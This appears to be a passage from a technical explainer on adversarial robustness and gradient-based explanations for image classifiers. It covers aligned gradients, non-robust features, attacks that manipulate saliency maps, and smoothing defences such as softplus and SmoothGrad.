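In the four-pixel image (1, 1, 0, 0), the first two pixels show an object and the other two are grey background. A linear classifier with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) gives the image a score of 2, and so does one with weights (1, 1, 7, −7). The image is 2/√2, or about 1.41, from the first classifier's boundary, and an attacker has to subtract (1, 1, 0, 0) to reach it, which erases the object. It is only 2/10, or 0.2, from the second classifier's boundary, and subtracting (0.02, 0.02, 0.14, −0.14) is enough to reach it while leaving the object clearly visible. The gradient of the first classifier's score looks like the object, while the gradient of the second's is mostly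 noise in the background.

Adding a constant to the score breaks the exact equality, and deep networks are not linear. To test how far the connection still holds, Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness by penalising large gradients of the loss. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness of the network. But across individual photographs given to one network, alignment and robustness had no visible correlation, so a clear heat map for one photograph is no evidence that the network's answer is hard to change. On handwritten digits, the two were highly correlated for individual images, although the median alignment levelled off in the most robust networks.

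### Training for clear gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse. They trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images, and then measured robustness. Their loss is

prediction loss + λ Σₖ [1 − cos(∇*f*ₖ(*x*), *g*ₖ(*x*))]

where *f*ₖ is the score of class *k* and *g*ₖ is a target direction. The added term is 0 when every gradient points the same way as its target.

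Nobody knows what the correct targets are, so the researchers tried several. The simplest target points from the training image towards one arbitrary image of class *k*. The most successful came from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model can estimate which change would make an image more typical of class *k* and which would make it more typical of images in general. The target is the first change minus the second.

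The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack limited in total length (0.5) | Attack limited per pixel (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, limited in total length | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
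| Adversarial, limited per pixel | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Adversarial training still worked best against the attack used in training. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the limit on total length to 1, however, the network trained on diffusion gradients kept 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for the network trained against the weaker attack. Increasing λ made the gradients look more like objects and the networks more robust.

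Training for aligned gradients can clearly produce robustness, but it is less clear that the gradients have to make sense to people. Pointing every gradient towards one arbitrary picture, a crude idea of what a class looks like, produced most of the gain. As with the explanation penalties in the previous section, a comparison with meaningless targets would show how much the meaning matters. Ganz and colleagues also judged alignment by eye.

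### Whether a clearer map is more faithful

Gradients are just as accurate for a standard network as for a robust one. In the four-pixel example, the noisy gradient (1, 1, 7, −7) correctly describes the second classifier, which does depend on the background. Adversarial training produces a clearer map because it changes the network. If the standard network is the one in use, the robust network's map may describe it incorrectly, even though that map is more plausible.

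Alignment is also a poor test of faithfulness. For a given image, it is highest when the map is a copy of the image, whatever the network has learned. Etmann and colleagues also note that in a picture of a digit on a black background, the black pixels are 0 and add nothing to *x* · gradient, even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke there.

According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that a developer can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, a network might score "cat" as 3*x*₁ and "dog" as *x*₁. Adding 10*x*₂ to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. But the gradient of the cat score changes from (3, 0) to (3, 10), so a heat map of that score would now highlight *x*₂. The gradient of the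 difference stays (2, 0) and is safer to explain.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the attack used to train them depends on their gradients. This argument doesn't cover the example, since adding the same amount to both scores leaves the adversarial loss unchanged too.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The noise in a standard network's gradient may reflect something real in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature *f* useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] is above 0. It is robust if the correlation stays positive after the worst allowed change:

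E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

The 10,000 weak features in the made-up task are useful but not robust. To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took each CIFAR-10 training image and chose a target class for it.
2. They changed the image very slightly, until a standard network assigned it to the target class.
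3. They labelled the image with the target class, so a picture of a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

With random target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In another version, all images of one class had the same target class, so a network that relied on the visible objects would consistently misclassify ordinary photographs. The new network still classified 43.7% correctly, so it must have learned patterns from the faint changes that also held for ordinary photographs.

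Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on fragile patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. They also criticise methods that build human expectations into the explanation, because these hide patterns that the model uses. Getting readable explanations requires influencing what the model learns, which adversarial training does by making fragile patterns useless.

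*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues, more optimistically, that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. These non-robust features may therefore be easier to interpret than an adversarial change makes them seem. Others are artefacts of the data set, unrelated to the visible object.

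Some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns at all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular network. To detect them, they train four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights. They then compare the average output of these four on the original and the attacked image:

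score = (distance between the two outputs) / (usual distance between outputs for ordinary images of the two classes)

A score near 1 means that the attack also changes the class the other networks predict, so it probably used a pattern in the data. A score near 0 indicates a bug. On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the successful weak attacks on a standard network exploited bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used patterns in the data. Adversarial training protected against both.

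In another experiment, Crawford and colleagues used attacks designed not to work on other networks. Slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring the attacked images restored the original label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the false label 95% of the time. The difference matters for diagnosis because an engineer can look in the training data for the pattern if an attack exploits a predictive one, but may find nothing there if it exploits a bug. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds of adversarial example probably lie on a continuum.

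Superposition, the sharing of neurons by many concepts, could be another source of weakness. Suppose that 1,000 unrelated concepts each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1. Changing the strength of each by 0.01, with the right sign, moves the cat signal by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, as much as adding a cat to the image. This arithmetic shows only that attacks could work this way. If they do, reducing superposition should make a network both easier to interpret and harder to attack. The experiments in this section so far used image classifiers, so they don't establish how far their results carry over to language models.

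### The same answer with a different explanation

An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the network's answer. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly. They explained the labels with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. After they moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000.

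Deliberate changes of the same size altered the explanations more. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted region to a cloud above the truck, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack. Explanations based on influential training images were fragile too. After an attack on a flower classifier, an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five.

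Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken. The gradient is correct before and after the attack, and the two maps differ because the network responds differently at two nearly identical inputs. A function of one input shows how this can happen:

*f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.001 sin(10,000*x*)

Although the output never differs from *x* by more than 0.001, its slope is 11 at *x* = 0 and −9 at *x* ≈ 0.0003. Both slopes are correct, but neither is much use for understanding how the output depends on *x* over larger distances. Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 add up to about 1 because the ripples cancel.

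Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new heat map freely. They search for an altered image *x*′ that minimises

‖*h*(*x*′) − target map‖² + γ‖*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)‖²

where *h* is the explanation and *g* is the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps all the class scores nearly the same. This worked for six attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A picture of a dog could have the heat map of a cat, and one heat map even spelled out that someone had manipulated it. A developer can also build a biased model that looks innocent to explanation methods that work by altering the input.

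### Curvature and smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the output. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the gradient's direction changes abruptly.

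A smooth replacement for ReLU is softplus(*t*) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(β*t*)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. For a network with softplus, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, if *n* is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two nearby points *p* and *q* on the surface

‖*n*(*p*) − *n*(*q*)‖ ≤ β*C* · *d*(*p*, *q*)

Here *d* is the distance along the surface and *C* depends on the network's weights. A smaller β therefore limits how far an attacker can turn the gradient.

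Their remedy is to replace ReLU with softplus, with β of about 1, when computing the explanation and leave the network otherwise unchanged. If the input to a ReLU moves from −0.1 to 0.1, its slope jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with β = 1 moves only from 0.475 to 0.525. On manipulated images, using softplus largely restored the original heat maps, and SmoothGrad had a similar effect. In a network with one layer, the two methods are mathematically equivalent if SmoothGrad's noise has a suitable distribution. Softplus needs a single pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50, one for each noisy copy of the image. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation, but with less success.

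Smoothing makes an explanation less faithful to the network. At an input of 0.1, the ReLU's real slope is 1, while the smoothed slope of 0.525 belongs to a different network from the one in use. The smoothed slope may still be the better summary when the kinks arose by chance in training. But if the network relies on fine patterns like those Ilyas and colleagues found, smoothing can hide them.

The alternative is to make the network itself smoother. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) combined a penalty on large weights, softplus in place of ReLU, and a penalty on the network's second derivatives during training. They then added slight random noise to CIFAR-10 images, a milder test than a deliberate attack, and correlated the heat maps from before and after. With the training changes, the average correlation rose from 0.32 to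 0.73 for plain gradients, from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. These maps describe the network in use, but the method requires retraining it, and too strong a penalty reduces accuracy.

### What a stability score measures

One measure of stability, max-sensitivity, takes the worst case over all small changes to the input:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ *r* of ‖*h*(*x* + δ) − *h*(*x*)‖

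Researchers usually estimate this measure from random samples, which can miss the worst case. It needs no gradients, so it also applies to explanation methods that only query the model. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that noise with little effect on a digit classifier's probabilities greatly changed some explanations. LIME was the most sensitive method, partly because it scores whole patches rather than pixels.

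A method that always returned the same map would score a perfect 0, so a good score doesn't show that a map depends on the network. Guided Backprop's maps for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a correlation of 0.78 under noise, compared with 0.32 for plain gradients. But its maps also hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers.

An unstable explanation can also be faithful, since it should change if a small change to the input makes the network reach the same answer in another way. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) describes relative stability measures, which also account for how much the model's internal representation and output have changed. An explanation that changes while both stay nearly the same is more suspicious than one that changes along with them.

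Wei and colleagues studied a different kind of robustness: whether an explanation method works equally well for all inputs. They used DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, to explain the classification of artificial time series. Corrupting the 15% of points that it ranked highest reduced the model's normalised score by 0.66 on average, but for some series the score hardly fell. A doctor reading the explanation for one patient's heart trace therefore can't tell from the average whether the method worked for that patient.
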